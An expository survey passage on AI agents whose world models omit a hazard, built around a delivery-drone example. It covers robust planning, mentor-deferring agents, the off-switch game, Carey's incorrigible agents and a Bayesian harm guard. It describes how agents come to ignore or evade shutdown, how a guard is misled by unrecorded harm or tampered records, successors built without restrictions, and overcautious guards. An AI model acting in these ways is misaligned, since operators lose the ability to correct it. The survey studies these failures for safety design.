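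Lanzani uses the same mechanism to explain why central banks have alternated between strict and loose policy. The bank in the model chooses between a conservative policy and an aggressive one that accepts more inflation to reduce unemployment. Its models omit the extra variability in inflation that the aggressive policy causes. Under the conservative policy, the data fit these models well, so the bank distrusts them less and becomes aggressive. The data then fit badly, and the bank returns to the conservative policy. It spends more time on the aggressive policy when a given rise in inflation reduces unemployment more.

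Lanzani gives two reasons why an intelligent agent may not notice the cycle and stop. The switches come at random times, which the agent can't fully predict, and the agent approaches indifference between the actions, so it has little to gain from breaking the pattern. That gain is small by the agent's own valuation, but the designers know that the highway is worth −4 and the pad 0, so they clearly prefer the pad.

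### How quickly distrust should respond

The rule that an agent ends up following depends on how readily misfit makes it distrust its model. Lanzani distinguishes agents whose distrust is the total misfit divided by *ct* from lenient agents, whose distrust eventually becomes negligible by comparison, and demanding agents, whose distrust eventually becomes far greater. An agent that divides the misfit by the square root of *t*, for instance, is demanding. The table applies the results to the drone with the hazard at 0.001, except that the drone can now watch the highway from its pad.

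| How the agent treats misfit | Rule if its behaviour settles | Drone's choice |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient | Expected utility under the best-fitting models | highway |
| Divides it by *ct* | Relative-entropy penalty around the best-fitting models | pad, if *c* is below about 4 |
| Demanding | Worst case over everything its models allow | pad |

These results apply when the models fail to explain the data from the action the agent settles on. If a model explains those data exactly, distrust disappears for all three agents, and the action is a self-confirming equilibrium. This kind of distrust would not help the drone that always used the doorstep.

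Lanzani argues for dividing by *ct* because it can provide two guarantees. The first is safety, which means the long-run average payoff is never much below what the agent could secure whatever happened (0 for the drone). The second is consistency, which means the average payoff is close to the best available if one of the models is nearly right. For any tolerance, some *c* gives both, provided that the same model fits best whatever the agent does. In some decisions, neither lenient nor demanding agents can have both. Expected utility isn't safe, as the coin example shows, and permanent maxmin isn't consistent.

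In the version that the journal posted ahead of publication, Lanzani no longer requires a single best-fitting model, but the resulting guarantee is weaker. An agent with a nearly correct model may then still do as badly as a correctly specified agent caught in a self-confirming trap. The same version compares the rule with one by Epstein and Schneider, in which a maxmin agent discards models that fit the record badly. That agent grows more confident about which of its models is best but never doubts the set as a whole, and Lanzani reports that no version of Epstein and Schneider's rule provides both guarantees.

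No single value of *c* works for every decision. The drone that can't see the highway from its pad needs a *c* of about 0.1 to keep its average loss to 0.1 a day. A designer can't calculate this value without knowing how bad the hazard is.

Any misfit also raises distrust, whether or not it comes from the error that matters. In the tax example, distrust makes the worker earn less, which is an improvement. Lanzani finds some support for this in a study by Alex Rees-Jones and Dmitry Taubinsky, in which about 40% of people held the flat-tax belief but 20% fewer acted on it. But the worker's distrust comes from misjudging how much tax bills vary at random. If the worker's model had the right amount of variation, it would fit every bill, and the worker would stop distrusting it while still being wrong about the tax rate.

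In another of Lanzani's examples, distrust makes a mistake worse. A buyer bids too little because the buyer's model omits the fact that sellers ask more for better goods. Bidding nothing has a certain result, so distrust lowers the bid even further. The drone benefits from distrust only because the action with a certain result, staying on the pad, is also the safe one.

### Quiet records and irreversible harm

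A rare hazard produces long quiet periods. Suppose the drone with *c* at 1 makes 1,000 landings on a closed road and then moves to open roads, where the hazard is 0.05. Without the earlier record, one accident in the first 54 landings would make it cautious. With the record, the misfit from each accident is spread over so many uneventful landings that the drone becomes cautious only after about 29 accidents, in some 580 landings. Lanzani assumes that the true probabilities never change, so the guarantees don't cover the move, but a designer who used the rule would still face this delay.

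The guarantees concern average payoffs over an unlimited future. An early disaster, however large, disappears from such an average because infinitely many later rounds outweigh it. But there may be no later rounds if the first accident kills somebody or destroys the drone. The rule also doesn't make the drone noticeably more cautious before the first accident. Until then, the misfit is about 0.001 per round, which corresponds to a θ of about 1,000, and the drone behaves like an expected-utility agent. At a true hazard of 0.05, it has a 64% chance of at least one accident in its first twenty landings.

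If every model rates the hazard at zero, the theorems don't apply, because Lanzani requires each model to give positive probability to whatever can really happen. A record without accidents then fits the models perfectly and gives the agent no reason to distrust them. The first accident makes the LLR infinite, which signals that the models are wrong, but no finite λ lets the adversary add a hazard that they rate at zero. If the models have no outcome for traffic, an accident doesn't produce even this signal, because the drone records it as a delivery.

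### Planning against the worst transition

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error, often in a simulator, to make a sequence of decisions. The task is usually described as a Markov decision process, which lists the possible states, actions and rewards, and the probability of each next state given the current state and action. A policy specifies what to do in each state. *Sequential Decision-Making under Uncertainty* (Ou and Bi, 2024) reviews the robust version, in which the designers replace the single table of transition probabilities with a set of possible tables, called an uncertainty set, and look for the policy with the best total reward under the worst table in the set.

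Versions of the idea date from the 1970s, and the modern form comes from two papers of 2005, one by Garud Iyengar and the other by Arnab Nilim and Laurent El Ghaoui. Both work backwards from the end of the task. The value of a state is the best the agent can do, over its actions, at

reward now + worst expected value of the next state.

This calculation relies on a condition called rectangularity, which lets the adversary choose its transition probabilities separately in each state. Without it, the general problem is NP-hard, so researchers don't expect to find a method that is fast in every case. In the most pessimistic common version, the adversary sees the agent's action before choosing the probabilities. Ou and Bi note that policies are generally less cautious when the adversary has to choose first.

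All of this assumes that the designers know the reference table. A learning agent has to estimate the table from its experience in the states it visits.

### A state that training never visits

Lu, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Interactive Data Collection*, show how much can go wrong with only two states. The good state gives a reward of 1 per step and the bad state gives 0. Each episode has three steps and starts in the good state. In training, the good state always leads back to itself. From the bad state, one of two actions returns the agent to the good state with a high probability and the other with a lower one. The two possible worlds differ only in which action is better.

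The agent guards against every transition table within a total variation distance ρ of the training table. The adversary moves the agent from the good state to the bad state with probability ρ, so the worst-case reward now depends on what the agent does in the bad state. The agent never reaches the bad state in training, so two worlds that differ only in that state produce the same training records, and every algorithm has to guess how to act there.

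Suppose ρ is 0.05, the better action succeeds with probability 0.9, and the worse one succeeds with probability 0.1. Working backwards gives a worst-case total reward of 2.895 for a policy that picks the better action and 2.855 for one that picks the worse. The difference of 0.04 is small but stays the same in every episode. An algorithm that guesses at random therefore falls short by 0.02 per episode on average, which adds up to 20 over a thousand episodes and 20,000 over a million.

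Lu and colleagues call this accumulated shortfall regret. An algorithm that learns has regret that grows more slowly than the number of episodes. They prove that in at least one of the two worlds, any algorithm's regret is at least proportional to

ρ × *H* × *K*,

where *H* is the number of steps per episode and *K* is the number of episodes. (The factor *H* comes from a longer version of the example.) The regret concerns performance under the worst transition table. In training itself the agent collects the full reward every time, so its designers would see no sign of trouble.

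Making the bad state barely reachable in training, instead of unreachable, helps a learner little. Lu and colleagues consider a case in which the good state leads to the bad one with probability 2⁻ᴴ, where H is the number of steps per episode. With thirty steps, the agent would see the bad state about once in 36 million episodes. The number of episodes it would need to learn how to act there grows exponentially with H. Lu and colleagues also report an essential flaw in the proof of an earlier paper by Dong and colleagues (2022), which had claimed efficient learning when training can reach every state.

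The result depends on letting the adversary add new states, which much of the literature doesn't allow. Lu and colleagues point out that earlier work on efficient learning with total variation sets used a definition of the distance that implicitly required absolute continuity. A designer who takes a total variation method from those papers may therefore get an adversary that cannot raise any of the model's zero probabilities. Lu and colleagues show that the earlier results also hold under the wider definition, because the learner in those papers had better data.

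Some of that earlier work let the learner sample what happens next from any state and action, including states it would never reach by itself. The rest gave the learner records that covered the relevant states. The learner can find out from either source which action works in the bad state. For a drone, the source might be a simulator that can start a flight with the engine already dead, or logs from other drones whose engines failed.

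### Writing off the unseen state

Lu and colleagues also find a condition under which an agent can learn from its own training alone. They assume that in some state even the best policy has a worst-case value of zero, the lowest possible. The clearest case is a fail-state, which the agent can never leave and where it receives no reward. A crashed drone is an example if the rewards are rescaled so that a wrecked drone receives 0 at every step and no reward is negative.

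With such a state available, the adversary always sends its share ρ of the probability there, and nothing the agent could learn about the state would make any difference. The worst expected value of the next state becomes

(1 − ρ) × (worst expected value when no training probability rises by more than a factor of 1/(1 − ρ)).

The second factor involves only states that training can reach. It limits the adversary in the same way as CVaR does. The agent counts a share ρ of its future as lost and can plan the rest from its own data.

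The learning algorithm in the paper counts transitions to estimate the training table, and adds a bonus to actions that it has seldom tried so that it explores them. To come within ε of the best worst-case value, it needs an amount of experience proportional, up to logarithmic factors, to

min(*H*, 1/ρ) × *H*²*SA* / ε²,

where *S* is the number of states and *A* the number of actions. With ρ at zero this is *H*³*SA*/ε², the best possible figure for ordinary reinforcement learning. With 100 steps and ρ at 0.05, the first factor falls from 100 to 20, so the more pessimistic agent needs about a fifth of the experience. It learns faster because it writes off another 5% of the future at every step, which makes events late in the episode matter less.

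The fail-state condition suits irreversible harm, because nothing the agent does afterward can reduce it. Lu and colleagues apply the condition to a shop that orders stock under uncertain demand and enters a permanent emergency state once its unfilled orders pass a threshold. The condition doesn't suit a hazard whose harm depends on what the agent does next. For example, a drone that loses power over a crowd may still be able to glide to an empty field. If its designers treat loss of power as a fail-state, the drone will plan to avoid it but will have no reason to learn to glide.

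### Rare transitions under relative entropy

A relative-entropy set avoids the two-state problem because the adversary can't use a transition that never happens in training. Transitions that are possible but rare are still difficult. In *Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets*, Wang, Bastian and colleagues (2026) study how much data such an agent needs when it can sample from any state and action. Their bounds depend on the smallest positive transition probability in the reference table.

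If the radius of the set is small enough compared with both this probability and the agent's planning horizon, learning takes about as much data as it does without robustness. Radii that small give little protection against a rare hazard. The agent that puts the hazard at one in a million needs a radius of 0.082, which is 82,000 times that probability. Wang and colleagues show that, for moderately large radii, the data needed in the hardest problems is inversely proportional to the smallest positive probability, so a hazard a thousand times rarer can require a thousand times as much data.

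With a relative-entropy set, the adversary can greatly inflate the probability of a rare transition, but only if the agent has observed that transition. If a transition has a probability of 0.001 and the agent takes 1,000 samples, there is a 37% chance that it never appears. Its estimated probability is then zero, and the adversary can't raise it at any radius. An agent that samples too little can therefore end up rating a rare hazard at zero.

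At very large radii the problem becomes simpler again. Wang and colleagues prove that once the radius reaches the logarithm of one over the smallest positive probability, the adversary can put all the probability on the worst next state that the reference table allows. That radius is about 6.9 if the smallest probability is one in a thousand and 13.8 if it is one in a million. The agent then needs to know only which next states are possible. The number of samples this takes per state and action is roughly one over the smallest probability, so about a thousand in the first example and a million in the second.

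All these bounds depend on the smallest positive transition probability. If the hazard's probability in training falls from one in a million to zero, it drops out of the calculation and the next rarest transition takes its place. The problem then looks easier to learn, even though the agent has lost the only transition that could have taught it about the hazard.

### Avoiding a state and knowing how to act in it

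Designers who want the agent to learn from its own training thus face a trade-off. If the uncertainty set can add unseen states, the agent plans for dangers that it may have no way to study. Restricting the set to the support of the training data lets the agent learn everything its decision rule requires, but the rule then leaves out the unseen danger.

The trade-off does more harm when the agent needs to handle the hazard than when it only needs to avoid it. In the two-state example, both actions in the good state leave the agent equally exposed, so it can't avoid the hazard by choosing between them, and its worst-case reward depends on a skill it can't acquire. In the running decision, a total variation set can keep the drone on its safe pad, where it doesn't need to know what to do after landing in traffic.

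That caution also stops the agent from learning. A drone that never goes near traffic collects no evidence about it, so it can't discover that one stretch of highway is empty at night. It also gets no practice in leaving the road if the wind blows it there. Designers who know of the hazard can supply this experience by starting simulated flights in the middle of traffic, but they then have to simulate the traffic as well as identify it as a hazard.

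Simulated flights can repair the omission only if the agent's list of states includes the hazardous one. If the list contains "landed" but not "landed in traffic", the drone can't tell the state in which the simulated flights start from a doorstep landing, so it combines what it learns from both into a single estimate. If most of its landings are on doorsteps, that estimate will make landing on the highway look nearly as safe as landing on a doorstep.

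## Bayesian agents that defer to a mentor, an off switch or a guard

A simulator can give a drone experience it couldn't safely collect itself. Designers can also build the drone to hand over a decision when it is unsure. AI safety researchers have proposed agents that hand decisions to a mentor, agents that let a person switch them off, and separate programs that block an agent's dangerous actions. Most of these safeguards use Bayesian probabilities to decide when to defer or block, so a prior that leaves out the hazard can stop them from working.

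### Planning for the worst plausible model

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent with a possibly infinite list of world models. Each model predicts the next observation and reward from everything that has happened so far, so it can describe a world that changes or contains traps. The agent gives every model a positive prior weight and updates the weights by Bayes' rule.

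Before each action, the agent ranks the models from most to least probable and selects them in that order until their combined probability exceeds a number β. It then scores each plan by its lowest expected reward under any of the selected models, which Cohen and Hutter call the pessimistic value, and follows the plan with the highest score. This is the maxmin rule applied to a set of models that changes with the evidence.

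Rewards in this theory lie between 0 and 1, so the rewards in the running decision must be rescaled so that −99 becomes 0, the safe action's 0 becomes 0.99, and 1 stays 1. Suppose the drone gives a weight of 0.90 to a model without traffic, 0.08 to one with the true hazard of 0.05, and 0.02 to others. At β = 0.85 it uses only the first model, values the highway at 1 and lands there. At β = 0.95 it also uses the second model, under which the highway is worth 0.95, less than the safe action's 0.99, so it stays on its pad. If the second model had a weight of one in a million and the first had the rest, β would have to be at least 0.999999 for the drone to stay.

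A high β makes the agent reluctant to try anything new, so Cohen and Hutter add a mentor, who can be a person or a program already known to be safe. The agent keeps a second list of models, of the mentor's behavior. Before each action, it draws one world model and one mentor model at random, in proportion to their posterior weights, and calculates the reward that mentor would earn in that world. If this reward exceeds the agent's pessimistic value by more than a random positive margin, the mentor chooses the action. The mentor also takes over whenever every plan has a pessimistic value of zero.

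Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least about as well as the mentor, while the probability of asking for help falls to zero. The agent can also outperform the mentor. If the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between actions with rewards of 1 and 0.5, the agent eventually takes the better action more than half the time, whatever the value of β. The proofs don't establish how long any of this takes.

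### Events without precedent

The safety theorem concerns events that have never happened. An event can be anything that a program could recognise from the record of actions, observations and rewards, such as "the drone has just chosen to land on a highway". The designers don't have to describe the event to the agent, or even think of it. The theorem says that either the mentor brings the event about for the first time or it never happens, with probability at least

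1 − (1 − β) / (*c* × *w*).

Here *w* is the prior weight of the true environment, and *c* comes from the proof.

The proof uses a modified copy of the true environment that makes the same predictions until the event happens and gives zero reward from then on. Observations before the event fit both equally well, so until then the copy's weight stays at a fixed fraction *c* of the true environment's. If the copy is among the models the agent uses, any plan that starts by causing the event has a pessimistic value of zero. The agent then follows another plan, or the mentor takes over if every plan has a value of zero.

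The copy therefore has to stay in the set. Unlucky evidence can lower the true environment's weight, but the chance that the weight ever falls to one *k*th of its prior is at most 1/*k*. If β is close enough to 1, the copy leaves the set only when the weight falls that far. If *w* is 0.1 and *c* is 0.001, a 99% guarantee requires β = 0.999999. If *w* is one in a million and *c* is unchanged, the same guarantee requires 1 − β to be one in a hundred billion.

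The theorem holds only if the doctored copy is on the agent's list. Cohen and Hutter ensure this by including every model that a program can run within chosen limits on time and memory, and the event must be recognisable within similar limits. They also assume that the true rewards are always at least slightly above zero, so the −99 outcome would have to be slightly above the bottom of the scale. Finally, they assume that the agent can compute its posterior, which they admit is practical only for very simple lists.

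The theorem also requires the true environment to have a positive prior. If that prior is zero, the bound divides by zero, and the proof fails at the step that relates the copy's weight to the true environment's weight. The agent may still be cautious, because the wrong models on its list can have doctored copies too. But evidence can now shift weight among the wrong models without limit, and a suitable copy is not guaranteed to stay in the set. An agent with a short list can fail completely, as it does under the plain maxmin rule, if every model on the list represents highway landings as harmless deliveries.

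The guarantee covers only the first occurrence of an event. Once the mentor has landed on a highway, it no longer applies to the agent landing on one. If the mentor has practised only on a closed road, landing on an open road is still unprecedented and the guarantee still covers it, provided that the drone's records distinguish the two.

### Golden handcuffs

In *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) replace this design with a simpler one. They object that the 2020 agent has a complicated rule for asking the mentor, no guaranteed rate of learning, and a safety bound that weakens when the environment is complex.

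Their agent maximises ordinary expected reward. The true rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior allows rewards as low as −*L*, where *L* is a large number. After a long run of high rewards, the agent believes that trying something new could gain it little but lose it a lot. A mentor takes over whenever the expected value of the best plan falls to −1 or below, and also at random times that become rarer as the agent learns.

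Suppose the agent thinks that a new situation has probability *p* of making every later reward −*L*. Its value is at most 1 − (*L* + 1)*p*, so the mentor takes over once (*L* + 1)*p* reaches 2. If *p* is one in a million, *L* must be about two million. This is the same arithmetic as enlarging the loss in the running decision, and it fails in the same way if *p* is zero.

Ebtekar and Cohen avoid a zero by choosing the prior. It covers every environment that a computer program could simulate, and halves an environment's weight for each extra bit in the program's description. When a simple event happens for the first time, "every reward is −*L* from now on" is also simple to describe, so it has a positive weight. If *K* is the number of bits needed to describe the event, the agent never causes it before a mentor does as long as

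*L* ≥ 2^(*K* + *C*),

where *C* is a constant that doesn't depend on the event.

A larger *L* also protects against the agent repeating an event that mentors have already caused. The agent can cause an event for the *n*th time only if *n* × (log₂(*n* + 1))² exceeds *L* / 2^(*K* + *C*). If that ratio is 1,000, mentors must have caused the event 36 times before the agent can. A single highway landing by a mentor would therefore not be enough to let the agent land on a highway, whereas it could be under the earlier theorem.

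The safety proof does not depend on *w*, the weight of the true environment, so it holds even if *w* is zero, but the agent may then be useless. Ebtekar and Cohen's bound on the expected number of safety handovers is proportional to *L* × ln(1/*w*), which grows without limit as *w* approaches zero. If *w* is positive, the expected number is finite, and the agent's total shortfall against its best mentor grows more slowly than time.

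No computer can run this agent exactly, since its prior covers every possible program. Ebtekar and Cohen hope that neural networks can approximate it, but they report no experiments. They also point out that the agent can't tell good novelty from bad. A drone that has never landed on a doorstep or a highway has as much reason to avoid one as the other. The agent may also be unable to achieve results that no mentor can. It might also build a successor without its restrictions, and a mentor who took control of the original might be unable to stop the successor.

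The computing problem also affects other designs with mentors. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) presents a method that guarantees high reward in environments where some mistakes are permanent. According to the paper, an earlier method by Vanessa Kosoy (2019) requires computing a Bayesian posterior, which is intractable without strong assumptions. Kosoy's method also starts from a finite set of models that contains the true one.

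### What an agent gains by leaving its off switch alone

Designers program these agents in advance to hand over control. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) ask when an agent would choose to let a person switch it off. Their robot considers an action whose value to a human is *U*. The human knows *U*, but the robot has only a probability distribution for it. The robot can act without consulting the human, switch itself off for a value of 0, or announce its plan and wait. If it waits, the human either lets it go ahead or switches it off.

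A rational human allows the action exactly when *U* is positive, so waiting is worth the average of max(*U*, 0). The robot's incentive to wait is the difference between this and its best alternative:

Δ = E[max(*U*, 0)] − max(E[*U*], 0).

Δ is never negative. If the robot expects the action to be good, its best alternative is to act, which is worth E[*U*]. Since *U* equals max(*U*, 0) − max(−*U*, 0), the difference is then

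Δ = E[max(−*U*, 0)],

which is the average harm that the robot thinks the human would prevent.

In the running decision, suppose the human is an operator who can see whether traffic is coming. If the drone assigns probability *q* to traffic, waiting is worth 1 − *q* and acting is worth 1 − 100*q*. Δ is therefore 99*q* when *q* is below 0.01.

| Probability of traffic in the drone's model | Value of acting | Value of waiting | Incentive to wait | Operator error rate at which the incentive disappears |
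|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 (the true figure) | −4 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 16% |
| 0.001 | 0.9 | 0.999 | 0.099 | 9% |
| 0.000001 | 0.9999 | 0.999999 | 0.000099 | 0.01% |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0% |

The operator's veto is actually worth 4.95 per landing compared with acting, but the agent at zero computes no benefit from it. That agent is indifferent between waiting and acting, so even the slightest penalty for waiting makes it bypass the operator. The incentive to wait also shrinks quickly as a bell-curve belief narrows. If *U* has a mean of 1, Δ is about 0.083 at a standard deviation of 1, 0.004 at 0.5, and less than two millionths at 0.25.

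The last column assumes that the operator makes the wrong choice with the same probability whether or not there is traffic. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) shows that this kind of error can represent any irrationality in a choice between two options. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume instead that mistakes become rarer as more is at stake. This assumption hardly changes the one-in-a-million agent's decision, because the mistakes that make waiting less attractive are needless shutdowns on quiet days, when only 1 unit is at stake.

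If the robot is certain of *U*, waiting is optimal only if the human never errs. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think a robot is sometimes right not to wait. A self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, for example, shouldn't offer the child an off switch, because the car knows what it is supposed to do and the child doesn't. But a drone that wrongly gives traffic zero probability will treat a competent operator like the toddler, because it can explain the operator's use of the switch only as a mistake.

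Whether an AI should defer to a human depends on what each of them knows about the world, as well as on what the AI knows about the human's wishes. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) models an AI and a human who may each see only part of the situation. It shows that the AI can always defer to a rational human who observes everything the AI observes, and that it never needs to defer when it is fully informed. An agent whose model rules out the hazard can wrongly reason as if it were fully informed.

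Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, model the off-switch game with a robot that learns the human's utilities from her stated preferences. They prove that if the human sometimes errs, the robot will stay under her supervision only if it represents its uncertainty about her utilities, so a single best guess is not enough. They first published this result in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025). The newer paper adds that the way designers question a person can make her appear to err. If they force her to rank options that she can't compare, she may answer differently on different days, which gives the robot less reason to defer to her.

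Uncertainty alone isn't enough. *The Veto Variable* (2026) notes that the robot's uncertainty must be calibrated, and that the robot must see the human's interventions as sufficiently rational signals of what it should do. The agent that puts the hazard's probability at one in a million is uncertain but badly calibrated.

### Carey's faulty agents

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, objects that people want an off switch for cases where the designers have made a mistake, and the mistake may be in the very beliefs that are supposed to make the agent defer. (CIRL, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the general framework in which an agent learns what a human values while trying to help her.)

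In Carey's first game, a tempting action is worth 2 or −50 to the human, with equal probability, and a cautious one is worth 1. The human knows which value the tempting action has and advises the agent. But in 10% of cases, the agent's reward function contains a sign error that turns the −50 into 54, and the faulty agent takes the tempting action whatever the human says. The human therefore loses 50 in 5% of all cases, which lowers the expected value of the game by 2.5, more than any advice can make up for. A shutdown button doesn't help, because the faulty agent values being off at 0 and carrying on at 2 or more.

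Carey says that a wrong prior would cause the same problem. Suppose the reward function is correct, but the agent gives too little probability to the harmful case, worth −50. It thinks the human orders a shutdown 99.5% of the time in the harmful case and 0.5% of the time in the harmless one, so one order multiplies the odds of harm by 199. If the agent starts with a 0.001 probability of harm, the order raises it to about 0.17, and the agent values carrying on at −6.6 and shuts down. If it starts at one in a million, the order raises the probability to only 0.0002, and the agent values carrying on at 1.99 and ignores the order. It would need three independent orders before it obeyed, and an agent that starts at zero would never obey.

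Designers can instead program the agent to shut down whenever the human orders it. In Carey's game this makes the expected value positive again, at 0.9, because the human can recommend the cautious action and switch off any agent that ignores the advice. This fails if the agent can avoid the place where the shutdown button works. Rewarding the agent for shutting down doesn't fix this. If the reward is large, the agent shuts down even when it is working properly. If the reward exactly replaces what the agent would have gained by continuing, the agent obeys when avoiding the button would slightly reduce its total reward, but evades the button for even a tiny gain.

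Carey argues for a separate shutdown mechanism because engineers could verify one small module more easily than a whole prior and reward function. The theorems about deference hold if the prior is right, but the switch matters most when the prior is wrong. One partial reply is to have the agent follow the human's instructions for a while and check how well its model predicts them. A drone whose operator keeps refusing highway landings could then discover that its model is wrong without having an accident. Carey answers that a test for some kinds of error leaves the agent exposed to the others.

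Some recent proposals build obedience into the agent's preferences. Benavoli and colleagues give a shutdown instruction lexical priority, so no gain on the task can compensate for evading it. *The Veto Variable* describes a proposal by Elliott Thornley in which the agent has no preference between shorter and longer runs, so it can accept shutdown without being uncertain about its objective. Even a drone that gives traffic zero probability could then obey the off switch, but someone else would have to notice the traffic and press it.

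### A guard that uses the worst plausible theory

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) propose a guard, a separate program that checks each action an agent suggests and rejects it if the probability of harm may be too high. They compare the problem to taking advice from a committee in which one unknown member has the correct theory of the world. A majority vote may overrule that member. The guard could instead use the committee's highest estimate of harm, which can't be lower than the correct one but may come from a member whose theory is absurd.

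The guard therefore excludes theories that are too improbable. It ranks theories by posterior probability and keeps a theory if its posterior is at least α times the combined posterior of that theory and all the likelier ones. It then blocks the action if any remaining theory gives a probability of harm above a chosen threshold.

Write *P* for the prior of the true theory and δ for the chance of failure that the designers will accept. Bengio and colleagues prove that if

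α < δ*P*,

then with probability at least 1 − δ the guard keeps the true theory at every step, and so never underestimates the probability of harm. The reason is that the true theory's posterior has at most a δ chance of ever falling below δ*P*. A posterior of δ*P* or more is larger than α, and the combined posterior can't exceed one, so the true theory passes the test.

Suppose the true theory gives the highway a hazard of 0.05 and has a prior probability of 0.000001, while theories in which the highway is safe have nearly all the remaining probability. With δ = 0.01, α must be below 0.00000001. A guard that averaged over the theories would estimate the chance of harm at about one in twenty million and let the drone land. The guard that uses the worst plausible theory estimates it at 0.05 or more and blocks the landing.

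The running example nearly reaches the theorem's limit. If the guard watches the highway, each quiet day multiplies the true theory's weight by about 0.95, and after 90 quiet days in a row it falls just below δ*P*. The chance of such a run under the true theory is 0.95⁹⁰, or about 0.99%, just within the 1% that the designers accepted. The theorem also holds when conditions change, as long as the true theory describes the change. If that theory predicts no traffic on a closed road, quiet landings there don't count against it.

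With such a small α, any theory with a posterior of one in a hundred million passes, and if the most likely theory has half the posterior, up to 69 million others could pass too. One may predict that pizza boxes make doorsteps collapse, and another that drones catch fire if they stay on their pads. A single such theory is enough to block an action if it puts the probability of harm above the guard's threshold of 0.01. The guard may then reject the doorstep and the pad as well as the highway.

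Because the designers know the true hazard, they can reduce this excess by writing a theory that includes it. If they give that theory a prior of 0.1, α only has to be below 0.001, and at most about 700 theories could then pass alongside one that held half the posterior. If the true theory has zero prior, no positive α satisfies the condition and there is no bound. More data don't fix this, because the posterior can settle on a wrong theory that still underrates the hazard.

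Bengio and colleagues tested the guard in a simulated game. An agent chose one of ten actions at each step, for up to 25 steps, and a hidden string of ten binary digits determined each action's average reward. A reward above a certain level caused an explosion that ended the game, so the agent's objective conflicted with safety. Over 10,000 games, a guard with α close to zero rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions and little reward. With α close to 1, it rarely rejected anything, and explosions were frequent. At intermediate values of α, it performed much like a guard that averages over the theories.

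In this test, all 1,024 possible strings had equal prior probability. Even so, a 99% guarantee required an α below about 0.00001. The test therefore shows how much useful action the guard can block under a uniform prior, but not how it performs when the prior underrates the hazard. Bengio and colleagues list overcaution among the open problems and suggest that a mentor could show the guard which actions are harmless.

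Unrecorded harm is another difficulty. Suppose one theory predicts when harm occurs and another predicts when harm will be recorded. While the records are accurate, the evidence doesn't favour either. If the drone lands in traffic and the landing is recorded as "delivered", the evidence favours the second theory, and the guard learns that highway landings don't lead to reports of harm. Bengio and colleagues suggest that a guard could prevent the first such failure if the true theory counts tampering with the records as harm. That wouldn't help if the drone's records never had a category for landing in traffic.

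### Guards that a computer could run

Finding the worst plausible theory is harder than estimating the posterior, which is itself usually intractable. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes training a neural network to estimate posterior probabilities for statements in ordinary language. A guard would use the network to estimate how likely a specified harm is if the system takes a proposed action and if it abstains, and would block the action if taking it raises the probability too much. This comparison should stop the guard from rejecting an action merely because the same harm could happen anyway.

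Their main theorem addresses a different danger, that training might produce a predictor that hides harm in a coordinated way to serve its own goal. They argue that such predictors are rare and that their training method doesn't reward becoming one. They define safety relative to the ideal Bayesian posterior and leave open whether the data are good enough for that posterior to recognise the relevant hazards. The theorem also doesn't cover harm from honest mistakes. If the data contain little sign of traffic, an accurate predictor will report a low probability of harm, and the guard will let the drone land.

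### Whose doubt and whose knowledge

The designs differ in how much they rely on doubt inside the system and how much on a person or program outside the agent.

| Design | Doubt that the system needs | What somebody outside must do |
|---|---|---|
| Cohen and Hutter's agent | Positive weight on the true environment and its doctored copies | A mentor must avoid the hazard |
| Ebtekar and Cohen's agent | A prior over every computable environment | Mentors must avoid the hazard |
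| Off-switch game | A large enough probability that the human has a reason to object | An operator must recognise the danger in time |
| Programmed or top-priority shutdown | None | An operator must recognise the danger in time |
| Bayesian guard | Positive weight, in the guard, on the true theory | Designers must give the guard a good enough prior |

If a mentor always delivers to doorsteps out of habit, the pessimistic agents have no precedent for landing on a highway, even if the mentor knows nothing about traffic. An operator with an off switch has a harder job, because they must recognise a dangerous landing before it happens.

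A guard adds outside knowledge only if its prior or its data differ from the agent's. If designers train both on the same records, and the hazard rarely appears in them, both may underrate it. They can change this by adding a warning theory to the guard, much as they could give a maxmin agent a warning model.

A hazard that is missing from the agent's model affects the designs differently. The drone in the off-switch game doesn't need an outcome called "landed in traffic", because it will wait if it thinks the operator might object for a reason it can't describe. The pessimistic agents can avoid their first highway landing without knowing what could go wrong there, but only if their sensors distinguish highways from doorsteps. If the records describe both only as flat ground, the agents can't tell the first highway landing from the many doorstep deliveries the mentor has already made.

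## Infra-Bayesian agents: hypotheses that leave part of the world open

The safety guarantees of Cohen and Hutter's agent and the Bayesian guard depend on realizability, the assumption that the true theory of the world is among those the system considers. An agent smaller than its world can't rely on this assumption. Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel have been developing since 2020, gives such an agent hypotheses that describe only part of the world, and the agent plans for the worst case in whatever they leave open.

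Diffractor (Appel's pen name) and Vanessa explain in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* why the problem is hard to avoid. If simulating the world takes more computation than the agent has, no hypothesis that the agent can compute describes the world exactly. This is true of the real world, because it contains the agent itself and can contain more complex agents. To model traffic exactly, for example, a drone would have to simulate every driver, including those who brake when they see a drone. Brittany Gelb's *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* (2025) adds that the no-free-lunch theorems of learning theory prevent an agent from solving this by treating every environment as possible.

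Diffractor and Vanessa therefore want the agent to learn properties of its environment instead of the whole environment. For example, every second bit in a sequence may be 0 while the others follow no pattern that the agent can compute. The agent can still learn that every second bit is 0 and make no prediction about the rest.

### A set of distributions for each action

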